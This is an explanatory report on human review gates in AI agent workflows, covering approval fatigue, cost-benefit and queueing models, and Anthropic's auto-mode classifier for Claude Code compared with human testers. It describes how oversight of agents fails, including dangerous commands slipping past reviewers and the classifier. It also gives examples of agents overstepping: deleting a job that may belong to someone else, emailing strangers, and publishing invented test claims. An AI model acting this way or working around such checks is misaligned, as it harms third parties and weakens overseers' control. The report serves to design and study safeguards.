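# Human review gates in automated workflows: which checks protect people and which only cause delay

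## What a review gate is and whom it can protect

Many automated workflows built on AI stop at set points and wait for a person to approve the next step. Suppose a two-person company makes a bookkeeping program and asks an AI agent to find it more users. The agent writes a new import feature and tests it by running commands on the company's server. It then emails 300 bookkeepers whose addresses it found on the web, and publishes a page comparing the program with its rivals. One of the owners has to click "approve" before the agent runs each command, releases the new code to customers, sends the emails or publishes the page. By mid-afternoon she has clicked sixty times. The requests all look alike on her screen, though some of her clicks may have spared a customer, a bookkeeper or a reader some harm, while others only made the job finish at four o'clock instead of two.

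Writing for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define an agent in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* as a language model plus software that runs it in a loop of planning a step, acting with the available tools and observing the result. They reserve "workflow" for systems without that loop. In common usage, which is wider, an automated workflow is any chain of steps that software carries out without a person doing each one, whether an agent picks the steps as it goes or a programmer fixed them in advance.

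A review gate is a point where an automated workflow stops until a person approves, changes or rejects the next step. In coding tools, the gate is usually a runtime permission request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses this term for asking whether an agent may run a command, modify a file or access an outside resource. An editor's sign-off before publication is also a review gate. A waiting period is similar, but it is a fixed pause with no reviewer, meant to allow time for information to arrive or for someone to change their mind.

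### Before the action, after it, or only sometimes

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ways to have a person check an agent's actions. With approval before an action, the agent waits until a person agrees. With review after an action, the agent acts and a person inspects the result before the work continues or becomes final. With escalation, only selected actions go to a person and the rest proceed automatically. Typical triggers for escalation are sensitive data, irreversible steps and low confidence.

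The timing of a review matters because some actions can't be undone. Reviewing afterwards works well enough for the import feature, since the owner can revert a bad change before customers install it. It does little for the bookkeepers, because 300 emails can't be recalled once they are sent.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a dilemma that escalation is an answer to. Users who get too many prompts click "approve" by reflex, but too few prompts let irreversible damage through. The paper's design applies rules in order, some forbidding an action outright and others allowing low-risk actions without asking, and sends whatever is left to a person. It sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do.

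This shifts much of the protection from the reviewer to whoever writes the rules, because no person reviews an action that the rules wrongly let through. The two sorting questions also don't cover who bears the damage, so irreversibly deleting the owner's own notes and irreversibly emailing a stranger can fall into the same category.

### What outsiders stand to lose

A third party is someone affected by the workflow who neither runs it nor asked for its output. In the example, these are the 300 bookkeepers, the readers of the comparison page, and the clients whose bank details are in customers' ledgers. They can lose attention, trust or safety, and these losses require different gates.

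Attention is the time people spend on messages or contributions they never asked for. If an agent emails 300 bookkeepers and each spends one minute on the email, the agent has used five hours of their time with almost no effort by the sender. Agents in the AI Village, a public experiment, have emailed strangers in much this way. LLVM, an open-source project that makes tools for building compilers, had the same problem with code. The commit message for LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* records a growing volume of nuisance contributions written with language models during 2025. Under LLVM's *AI Tool Use Policy*, contributors must now read and review everything a model generated before they ask another member of the project to look at it. LLVM calls unreviewed output sent to maintainers an "extractive contribution", and judges a contribution by whether it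 is worth more to the project than the time needed to review it. The contributor's own review is therefore a gate that protects the time of the maintainers who review the work next.

Trust is confidence that a message, review or publication is what it is presented as. Suppose the comparison page describes hands-on tests of six rival programs, but the agent ran no tests. Even if the ranking is right, a reader who chooses by it is relying on tests that never took place. Once readers find out, they have less reason to believe the next comparison page, even if it is honest.

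Safety covers the loss of data, money or health. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes MIDAS, a system Michigan's unemployment agency used to detect benefit fraud. Without human involvement at any step, MIDAS flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor, charged them with fraud and, if they did not respond, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of these fully automated determinations were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which a human reviewer took part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure exactly what the reviewers contributed, but it suggests that they prevented many false charges and still let many others through.

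Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes a smaller, more everyday incident of its own in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The job could have belonged to someone else.

### How a stop can protect anyone

Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers who demand a human in the loop rarely say what that person should do. They list nine possible roles, including correcting errors, taking responsibility, slowing things down, and preserving a human job. Four mechanisms matter for third parties.

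A review gate protects people most obviously when a reviewer catches a fault. Its catch rate is the share of harmful items reaching the gate that it stops or corrects. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats this monitoring as signal detection, in which the reviewer looks for cues that something is wrong and can miss them because of a poor interface, too little time or too little training. Sometimes the cue isn't on the screen at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts like this were a factor in 31 of the reports. Reviewers also need the power to act on what they see, and Reid and colleagues warn of arrangements in which people can approve but cannot meaningfully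 intervene.

Catching a fault still protects nobody if another check would have caught it. A gate's marginal catch is the set of harmful items it stops that no other check in the workflow would have stopped. If the company's automated tests would reject the broken import feature anyway, the owner's review adds no protection for her customers. Her review may even do more harm than good, since every reviewer also blocks some harmless items (false stops).

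Authors may also take more care because they expect a review. LLVM relies on this when it tells contributors that they should be able to answer questions about their work. This effect depends on the author caring whether a reviewer finds mistakes. In an automated workflow, that author is usually the person who set up the agent and puts their name to its output. The effect also makes it hard to judge a gate from its records, because a reviewer who has rejected nothing for a year may be useless or may be the reason nobody submitted bad work.

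A gate can also protect people simply by delaying an action. Suppose the emails wait overnight, and in the evening a customer reports that the new import feature deletes rows. The owner cancels the mailing. She can do that without reading the emails, so a waiting period would have worked as well as a gate. Crootof and colleagues call this a friction role. The delay helps only if news could arrive in time and someone would act on it, or if someone will use the time to reconsider.

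The last mechanism is to make a named person answerable. Under LLVM's policy, the contributor is always the author and is fully accountable for the code, whatever tool wrote it. An outsider then knows whom to complain to, and that person has a reason to put things right. But answerability is easily misused. If the person could neither see the fault nor stop it, holding them answerable only benefits the organisation, by giving it someone to blame. Crootof and colleagues recount that Boeing at first blamed the pilots after two 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators then found a design flaw in the automated flight control and a lack of adequate information about it in the pilots' training materials.

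A gate is a protective check if it works for outsiders in any of these ways, so that removing it would leave some third party worse off. If it does none of this for anyone, it only causes delay, and removing it would just make the work faster and cheaper. A protective gate is worth having only if it prevents enough harm to justify the reviewers' hours it takes and the work it stops by mistake.

### Two cases the division misses

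Some gates protect only the workflow's owner. Suppose the agent tests its code on a scratch copy that holds no one else's data, and the owner approves every command. If a bad command wipes the copy, she loses an afternoon. She bears both the risk and the delay, so she can choose to keep or drop the gate. The bookkeepers have no such choice about the emails. If the command could reach the live database with the clients' bank details, the same prompt could also protect the clients. A gate's class therefore depends on what the agent can reach from that point, not on the wording of the prompt.

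Other gates do harm because people downstream take less care when they believe someone has already checked. For example, if the release notes for the import feature mention human approval, customers might install it without first trying it on a copy of their books. If the owner took only two seconds to approve it, those customers would have been safer with no gate and no mention of one. Crootof and colleagues call the human in this position a "stand-in", whose presence serves as proof that something has been done.

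Psychologists study a related effect called social loafing, which Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, define as lower individual effort on a task in a team than on the same task alone. They had people search circuit boards for defects, some working alone and others checking boards that a robot had already inspected. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reports that earlier studies found no loafing when the partner was only moderately reliable, and that a poor partner could even make people try harder. Applying this to customers rather than inspectors is only an analogy, but if it holds, a check that everyone knows to be sloppy does little damage, and the dangerous check is one that people still trust after it has stopped catching problems.

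### Why the approval rate proves little

Reviewers fail in two well-known ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it independently, and it can occur at the first prompt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence that it leads people to overlook problems that an automated system did not flag and to act on the system's wrong advice, to a degree that varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that follows many routine approval requests. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports involved users who had turned the prompts off entirely because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session.

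It is tempting to diagnose both from the approval rate, the share of all items a reviewer lets through. A reviewer who approves 97% of everything looks asleep. But take 1,000 items of which 30 are harmful, and three reviewers who each reject exactly 30:

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Harmful items stopped | False stops | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects every harmful item and nothing else | 97% | 30 | 0 | 100% |
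| Rejects 30 items at random | 97% | about 1 | about 29 | about 3% |
| Rejects 30 harmless items | 97% | 0 | 30 | 0% |

The algebra shows why. Let $b$ be the share of items that are harmful, $c$ the catch rate and $f$ the share of harmless items that the reviewer blocks. If every catch counts as a rejection, the approval rate is

$$A = 1 - bc - (1-b)f.$$

Knowing the approval rate $A$ still leaves three unknowns. If someone also knows $b$, the share of items that are harmful, then $c$, the share of harmful items the reviewer catches, can be at most $(1-A)/b$. For example, if 3% of items are harmful, a reviewer who approves 99.9% of all items catches at most one in thirty of the harmful ones. At a 97% approval rate, the limit is 100%, which rules nothing out. The limit doesn't hold if reviewers correct items and then approve them, because the log records those catches as approvals.

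The 97% approval rate is realistic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. It takes this as a hint that many users click without reading, but grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rate is consistent with either explanation. An earlier Anthropic post put it at 93%, and the rise could mean that users have become more careless or that the agent proposes fewer bad commands. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, but a person can turn down a harmless plan because she wants something else, so this isn't a catch rate either.

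A separate trial does bear on the question. Anthropic had a vendor replace one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, and only 13.6% of them refused it. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the figure while arguing for an automated replacement, so the result may not carry over to an engineer guarding her own database. But the trial did measure whether reviewers catch harmful requests. This method, called a seeded test, places known harmful items, made safe beforehand, in a reviewer's queue to measure the catch rate. Reid and colleagues recommend it as a routine control. It measures only the catch rate, so a gate that fails it may still protect people by making authors take more care before review, by creating a pause, or by putting a name on the approval.

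## Theory: when a check is worth its cost, its queue and its reviewer's attention

To work out whether a gate prevents enough harm to justify its cost, an owner has to estimate seven quantities for the average item that reaches it, such as one command or one email:

- $p$, the share of items that are harmful
- $d$, the catch rate
- $L$, the loss from a harmful item that gets through
- $c$, the cost of the reviewer's time per item
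- $w$, the cost of waiting per item
- $f$, the false-stop rate, meaning the share of harmless items that the gate blocks
- $V$, the value of a good item

(The formula for the approval rate used $b$ for the harmful share and $c$ for the catch rate. Here $c$ is a cost.)

Without the gate, the expected loss per item is $pL$. With the gate, a loss of $p(1-d)L$ remains, every item costs $c + w$, and the gate throws away value $V$ on the harmless items it blocks, which are a share $(1-p)f$ of the total. The gate pays when the loss without it is larger than all of this together:

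$$pL > p(1-d)L + c + w + (1-p)fV.$$

Subtracting the remaining loss from both sides gives

$$pdL > c + w + (1-p)fV.$$

The left side is the harm the gate prevents per item, and the right side is what the gate costs per item.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of an agent's commands is harmful, a harmful command costs \$5,000, reviewing and waiting together cost \$0.50 per command, and the reviewer never blocks a harmless one. For every 1,000 commands, the gate costs \$500 and gives the reviewer, on average, one chance to prevent a \$5,000 loss. The gate therefore saves money if the reviewer catches more than 10% of harmful commands.

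Even a bad reviewer can therefore be worth having. The testers in Anthropic's trial refused 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, and at that rate the gate in this example would prevent 68 cents of harm for every 50 cents it cost. But the margin is thin. If the reviewer also blocks 1% of harmless commands and each of those is worth \$20, false stops add 20 cents per command. The break-even catch rate rises to 14%, and the same reviewer now costs more than she saves. (If the agent can simply ask again, a false stop costs only the extra delay, and $V$ should be much smaller.)

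*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar condition for software that reads figures off financial documents. If $q$ is the probability that the software read a field correctly and $r_H$ the probability that the field is still wrong after review, review pays when

$$q < 1 - r_H - \frac{c}{L}.$$

No single confidence threshold therefore suits every item. An agent might assign 99% confidence to each of two actions, one of which would cost \$10 if it went wrong and the other \$5,000. The expected harm is 10 cents for the first and \$50 for the second, so a 50-cent review is worth paying for only on the second. The paper also lists complications that a practical model may need to include, such as errors that reviewers introduce. If the software misreads 1 field in 1,000 but 2 in 1,000 are wrong after people have corrected them, review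 makes the data worse, even if it is free. Reviewers can introduce errors this way only if they can edit the fields rather than just approve or reject them.

### What a look costs and what it catches

The cost $c$ depends heavily on what the reviewer has to do. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about AI in regulated firms, argues that a tool is worth using, even if people review everything, when checking an output costs much less than producing it, as with fields copied from a document, but not when checking costs nearly as much as making the decision. The paper therefore advises buyers to ask whether a tool signals when it is wrong and whether they can trace its citations, because these determine how much work review takes. On the bookkeeping company's comparison page, a claim about a rival program might take a minute to check if it links to a test record, but if there is no record,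 someone has to run the test.

Catching more errors also takes more effort. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models checking as something workers can do in more or less depth. A quick look finds the obvious errors, but finding the rest takes more work, such as recomputing a result or consulting an expert. The prompt to run "python3 setup.py" from the previous section is an extreme case. Glancing at it takes a second and catches almost nothing, while reading the script takes several minutes and might catch a lot. An owner who assumes that reviewers will spend only the time of a glance but catch as much as they would in a careful reading will greatly overestimate how good her gate is.

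The condition so far counts only the harm that a reviewer catches. If authors take more care because they expect a review, removing the gate would raise the harmful share from $p$ to some higher value $p_0$, and the harm prevented per item becomes

$$\left[p_0 - p(1-d)\right]L.$$

Suppose the harmful share would double to 2 in 1,000 without the gate. The gate then prevents \$5 of harm per item even if the reviewer never catches anything. But $p_0$ is hard to know without removing the gate.

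A waiting period needs no reviewer, so $c$ is zero, and it blocks few good items. It is worthwhile when $pdL$ exceeds $w$, where $d$ is now the share of harmful items that people stop in time because they learn something new or change their minds.

### Adding an automatic check

Suppose the company now puts an automatic check in front of the owner, and it stops 90% of harmful commands. The harmful share of what reaches her falls to about 1 in 10,000, and the expected harm to about 50 cents per command. Her review still costs 50 cents, so it now breaks even only if she catches every remaining harmful command, whereas before she needed to catch 10%.

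The reviewer may also find the remaining harmful commands harder to spot, because a command that got past the automatic check probably looks harmless and may look harmless to her too. Her catch rate on all harmful commands would then be too high to use in the formula. The formula should use her marginal catch, meaning what she catches that the automatic check would miss, even if that check runs after her review.

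Two overlapping checks can each look useless while the other is in place. If the owner and the automatic check would both catch the same 90% of harmful commands, removing either one lets no more of them through, but removing both lets them all through. So she should remove one check at a time and redo the arithmetic after each removal.

The owner can also keep a human gate but review only the riskiest commands. Suppose the automatic check gives each command a risk score, and the riskiest 2% of the commands it lets through contain 80% of the remaining harm. Out of 10,000 commands, she reviews 200, which costs \$100. Those 200 contain an expected 0.8 harmful commands, or \$4,000 of harm, so she breaks even if she catches 2.5% of it. Reviewing all 10,000 would cost \$5,000, and she would have to catch all \$5,000 of the expected harm to break even.

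*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves a general version of this. With a budget of $k$ reviews, the lowest-cost policy sends a person the $k$ items with the largest expected saving, stopping early if the next review would save nothing. Each additional review saves no more than the one before. The proof assumes that the risk scores are accurate, meaning that about 5% of items scored at 5% are harmful, and that the reviewer is equally likely to err on harmful and harmless items. A reviewer who approves nearly everything badly violates the second assumption, because almost all her errors are missed harms.

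### Deming's all-or-none rule

Manufacturers had to decide when a check was worth its cost long before AI agents existed. In *Out of the Crisis*, the statistician W. Edwards Deming's rule for parts arriving at a factory was to inspect all of them or none. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) sets out the calculation. Let $k_1$ be the cost of inspecting one part and $k_2$ the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad part. Inspecting nothing is cheapest if the fraction of bad parts is below $k_1/k_2$, and inspecting every part is cheapest if it is above.

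This is the condition for a review gate with perfect detection, no false stops and no cost of waiting. Setting $d = 1$, $f = 0$ and $w = 0$ leaves $p > c/L$, which is Deming's rule in other letters. To see why inspecting half the parts is never best, suppose the factory inspects a random fraction $x$ of them. The cost per part, leaving out the replacement of bad parts, which costs the same either way, is

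$$xk_1 + (1-x)pk_2.$$

This is a straight line in $x$, so its lowest point is at one end or the other.

Deming's examples fall on either side of the break-even error rate. A television maker tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. About 1.5 in 10,000 were bad, and repairing a television with a bad circuit cost \$30, so testing would have paid only if at least 1 in 100 had been bad. The company was wasting nearly 30 cents per circuit, or almost \$18 on a television with 60 of them. In a department store, checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting a mistake later cost \$500. One transaction in 1,000 was wrong, twice the break-even rate, so the store should have checked them all.

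The rule depends on a stable process, one whose results vary only at random around a steady level. Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, wrote that a manufacturer cannot rationally predict anything about his product without this stability, and that it is an achievement rather than a natural state. An AI workflow can become unstable as soon as someone changes the model, the instructions or the tools. Suppose an agent does harm with 1 in 20,000 commands for months, and with 1 in 100 after an update. With the costs used above and a perfect reviewer, the break-even share is 1 in 10,000, so the owner should review nothing before the update and everything after it. She could not work this out from an average over the whole year.

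Some processes don't improve enough to run without full inspection. Papadakis, who supervised inspection technology at a manufacturer, tried Deming's rule on several production processes in 1985. He found that inspecting everything saved money where the rule called for it. Deming hoped that companies would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting everything, but several of these processes still needed full inspection after a long time.

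### Spot checks and clean records

Even when Deming's rule tells a factory to inspect nothing, the factory has to sample enough parts to know that its process is still stable. These samples do little to keep bad parts out. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, describes a supplier who delivers 1,000 parts a day and has had three bad parts per million. A delivery has a 99.6% chance of containing no bad parts, and inspecting 260 of the 1,000 raises this only to 99.7%. But if the sample does contain a bad part, the supplier's process has probably changed, and Baudin would inspect every part until the process recovers. In the same way, random spot checks on an agent will miss most rare harms but can show its owner that the agent has changed.

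Baudin also gives Laplace's rule of succession as a way to interpret a record with no failures. If every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start and $n$ deliveries in a row have been good, the probability that the next one is bad is $1/(n+2)$. By the same rule, after 1,000 harmless commands, the chance that the next is harmful is about 1 in 1,000. In the example above, the same share of commands was harmful, and the gate was worth keeping even if it caught only 10% of them. So an owner whose agent has run 1,000 commands without harm can't conclude from that record that the gate only causes delay.

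Deming also assumes that the factory tests every finished product before it leaves and that this test finds every bad part, so the worst outcome is a repair at the company's expense. This assumption fits review gates less well. The 300 emails get no final test after the owner approves them, and they can't be repaired once sent.

The cost of a harm that gets through is also harder to estimate. Baudin's only objection to the formula is that the cost of accepting a defective item is hard to assess, since most of it is damage to the company's reputation. Deming wrote in 1975 that no one can put a dollar value on an unhappy customer and the business lost with her. According to Curious Cat's *Deming Management Concepts*, he accepted that full inspection may be necessary where safety is at stake.

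The all-or-none result applies to which items to inspect, not to how thoroughly to inspect each one. Within a single document, the first minute of checking usually finds more than the tenth, so a partial check can be the best choice. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested whether an AI reviewer behaves accordingly. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked AI drafts by looking up company figures one line at a time, and its instructions included the error rate and the time that checks and missed errors would take. Nearly every review covered either all the lines or none, and the model switched between the two close to the break-even point. At an error rate of 5%, a full check took 27 minutes and skipping it lost an expected 30, and 54% of the reviews checked every line. Partial checks had some value in this task, so the model used them too little, although it lost little time as a result.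 The experiment involved one model and no people.

### Who pays and who gets hurt

In Deming's factory the same company pays for inspection and for its absence. At a review gate these costs often fall on different people. The owner pays for the reviewer's time and for most of the waiting, and she loses the value of good items that the gate blocks. Outsiders may bear most of $L$. If $L_o$ is the part of the loss that falls on the owner, and she counts only her own costs, she keeps the gate when

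$$pdL_o > c + w + (1-p)fV.$$

If the owner bears only \$250 of the \$5,000 loss from the harmful command in the earlier example, and her customers' clients bear the rest, her own expected loss is 25 cents per command. A 50-cent review then costs her more than it saves her, even if the reviewer is perfect, so she drops the gate. Counting everyone's losses, the gate would cover its cost if the reviewer caught just 10% of harmful commands. If the reviewer catches half of them, the owner has a reason to keep the gate only if she bears at least a fifth of the loss.

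The emails are a more lopsided case. At two minutes per email, the 300 bookkeepers lose ten hours in total, while the owner can approve or refuse the whole campaign in one minute. Counting only minutes, her review is worthwhile if it stops at least one such campaign in 600. But if she removes the gate, she saves that minute, while the bookkeepers lose the ten hours. They are unlikely to complain about losing two minutes each, so she probably won't hear about the lost time. Keeping the gate doesn't entirely solve this, because the owner making the decision also hopes to gain customers.

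She can cover all 300 emails with one decision, which helps. If the text is the same, approving each email separately would take 300 clicks and protect no one better.

*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam cost American firms and consumers almost \$20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised earned about \$200 million worldwide, or about \$100 of cost to others for every dollar earned. The ratio could be much lower for the owner's campaign, since she is writing to 300 bookkeepers and some of them may want the program. It would still have to fall a very long way before her interests matched theirs.

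*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that how much a firm deploying agents spends on checking depends on the share of unverified risk it bears through legal liability, insurance requirements, disclosure rules or damage to its reputation. As that share approaches zero, the firm cuts its checking budget to the lowest level it can manage. LLVM's policy requires contributors to do the checking without changing that share.

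Delay can harm third parties too. If the agent has written a fix for a security hole in the bookkeeping program, the clients' bank details stay open to theft for as long as the fix waits for approval. Part of $w$ then falls on those clients, and a gate meant to protect them may put them at risk.

### How waiting grows

The cost of waiting also depends on how busy the reviewer is. In the simplest model of a queue, one reviewer handles items in turn, they arrive at random, and some take longer than others. If the reviewer can handle $\mu$ items an hour and $\lambda$ arrive, the average time from arrival to decision is

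$$\text{time in system} = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}.$$

A reviewer who can handle 10 items an hour spends six minutes on each. If 8 arrive per hour, an item takes 30 minutes on average, including 24 minutes of waiting. If 9.5 arrive per hour, an increase of less than a fifth, the average quadruples to two hours. The delay grows this quickly because random arrivals come in clumps, and a reviewer who is busy 95% of the time has little free time to clear a backlog. At 10 or more an hour, the queue grows without limit.

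| Arrivals per hour | Average time per item | Items waiting or under review | Delay that one more item adds, summed over all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes | 1 | 24 minutes |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 4 | 2.5 hours |
| 9 | 1 hour | 9 | 10 hours |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 19 | 40 hours |

Doubling the review load, as happened at one company described later in this report, can therefore add little delay or a great deal. This reviewer's average time per item would rise from 7.5 minutes to 10 if the load went from 2 to 4 items an hour, but from 11 minutes to two hours if it went from 4.75 to 9.5.

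Owners tend to overlook the last column of the table. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, criticise earlier models for treating a human review as a fixed cost per item. They argue that, with a fixed team, the real cost is the delay each item sent to a person causes for all the items behind it. *Queue & AI* (2026) sets the cost of a reviewer's time equal to the extra waiting it creates. As a result, drafts below a certain risk are not worth reviewing. Above that threshold, the reviewer should spend more time on riskier drafts, but the time rises only with the logarithm of the risk.

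Suppose an hour's delay to one item costs \$1. At 5 arrivals an hour, one more item causes 40 cents' worth of delay. At 9.5 arrivals an hour, it causes \$40 worth. That is eight times the \$5 of expected harm per command in the earlier example, so adding the item to the queue wouldn't be justified even if the reviewer were perfect.

Wang and Rachev analyze workflows in which each item has a risk score and only items above a threshold go to a person. They find that the threshold should rise as the backlog grows, so that riskier items pass without review when the team is busy. It should fall when the automated system becomes less reliable. If too many items arrive while the system is unreliable, no threshold can both meet the firm's safety standard and keep the queue from growing forever.

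The model assumes that reviewers make no errors, so every item sent to a person comes out right. More importantly for outsiders, it counts only the firm's own losses from an automated error, which are liability, fines and damage to its reputation. The policy it recommends is therefore the best one for the firm. When the queue is long, that policy saves the firm money by letting riskier emails go out without review, and the recipients bear any harm that the firm doesn't have to pay for.

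Reid and colleagues propose keeping the protection by setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When the load exceeds it, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Near the limit, small changes in review speed have a large effect. With 9.5 arrivals an hour, raising the reviewer's speed from 10 items an hour to 12 cuts the average time from arrival to decision from two hours to 24 minutes. But this keeps the protection only if the extra speed comes from clearer prompts or more staff, because a tired reviewer can also reach 12 items an hour by reading less.

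### A reviewer who tires

The queueing formula treats the reviewer as equally attentive all day. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models one whose catch rate falls as the reviews add up. If $\ell$ is the number of reviews so far and $C$ the reviewer's capacity, the probability of catching a dangerous action is

$$r(\ell) = \max\left(0.2,\ 1 - 0.02 \cdot \max(0,\ \ell - C)\right).$$

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews, and the catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further review. It reaches 50% at the 50th review and a floor of 20% at the 65th. It never recovers because the formula has no term for rest.

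Turan applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package, deploying to a test server or running a disguised command that deletes files. Turan labelled 42 safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and deliberately included many hard cases. An automated guard, made of fixed rules and a language model, gave each action a risk score. Actions that scored above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer, and the rest ran without review. A dangerous action could get through because the guard didn't escalate it or because the reviewer was too tired to catch it.

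Leaving fatigue out, Turan found that the cheapest policy was to escalate almost everything, given that wrongly running an action from the "block" group cost 50 times as much as a needless escalation. With fatigue in the model, escalating everything was no longer the safest choice:

| Reviewer capacity $C$ | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through when everything is escalated |
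|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Capacity mattered more than the escalation rate. Choosing the safest rate instead of escalating everything reduced the danger let through by 13 to 17 percentage points. Raising capacity from 10 to 50 reduced it by at least 30 points.

Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue, chose the numbers in the formula and tested no people, so none of this is evidence that people tire in this way. The result that more review can be less safe follows largely from that assumption, as Turan acknowledges. Turan also had language models play three reviewers, who agreed only moderately about which actions were risky (0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The cautious reviewer called 45 of the 125 actions safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. The next section covers experiments that measure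 how people's attention declines over a session.

The best rates in the table also shouldn't guide a real workflow, because two-thirds of Turan's test actions were dangerous, whereas most of the prompts a coding agent produces are probably routine. If only 1 in 1,000 is harmful and the guard can pick out most of those, the best escalation rate is probably far below 64%. The model also overstates reviewers' accuracy by treating them as perfect when fresh.

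Still, if real reviewers tire in anything like this way, the condition for a gate leaves out a cost. Suppose a reviewer is past her capacity and has 30 reviews to go before her catch rate reaches the floor. Adding one routine request ahead of those 30 lowers her catch rate on each by two percentage points. With \$5 of expected harm per item, that lets through another \$3 of harm, six times the 50 cents that the request seemed to cost. Removing a gate that only causes delay would then save time and also make the reviewer better at the gates that protect people. Even without removing a gate, she could prevent more harm by reviewing the riskiest items first, while she is fresh.

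## Experiments: how well people check the actions of AI agents

In Turan's simulation, the reviewer catches every dangerous action until fatigue sets in. In 2026, several teams showed real people faults and counted how many they stopped. The largest of these experiments used the permission prompts of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and compared human reviewers with the automatic check that was about to take over most of their work.

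### How auto mode replaces permission prompts

Claude Code calls tools to read files, edit them, and run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the default settings required the user to approve every file write and shell command, so nobody could start a large task and leave it running. Users could avoid the prompts by switching them off, which left them with no protection, or by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. But someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability.

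Auto mode instead leaves the decision to a classifier, a language model that checks tool calls before they run and blocks any that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Many calls skip the classifier. Anthropic lets the agent read and search files, since that changes nothing, and edit files inside the project, where the user can review the changes later. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the machine. It has more than twenty default rules. Some mainly protect the user, such as the rule against deleting cloud storage in bulk. Others protect people who share the user's systems, such as the rule against modifying jobs the agent didn't create.

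The classifier starts with a fast filter that allows or blocks each call, and blocks when in doubt. If the filter blocks a call, the model reasons about it at more length in a second step and can overrule the filter. On 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic's own staff, the filter alone had a false-stop rate of 8.5%, and the second step cut this to 0.4%. But on 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions, the second step raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. A request to tidy up a proposed code change, for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the code's shared history.

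The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations from the input so that they can't sway the classifier toward a wrong decision.

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user steps in only after repeated blocks, so nobody reviews a command that the classifier wrongly allows the first time.

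### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

Anthropic published its comparison in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default on most of its plans. In this trial, a vendor inserted one dangerous command into the session of each of 1,053 paid testers. The testers were doing coding tasks and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving the command did no damage.

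The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other cells of the table follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
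| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The right-hand side of the table shows how much human review would add to the classifier. If the testers had reviewed every command that the classifier allowed, they would have stopped 6 of the 116 that it missed, or about 5%. This would have raised the combined catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped 13.6%, or about 16. So the commands that got past the classifier were also harder for people to spot.

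In the earlier cost example, a reviewer with the testers' catch rate prevented 68 cents of harm per command as the only check, which just justified her cost of 50 cents. Behind the classifier, she prevents about 3 cents of harm for the same 50 cents. Her review would pay for itself only if a harmful command cost at least about \$88,000, instead of the \$5,000 in the example. Some mistakes on a live database could cost that much, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

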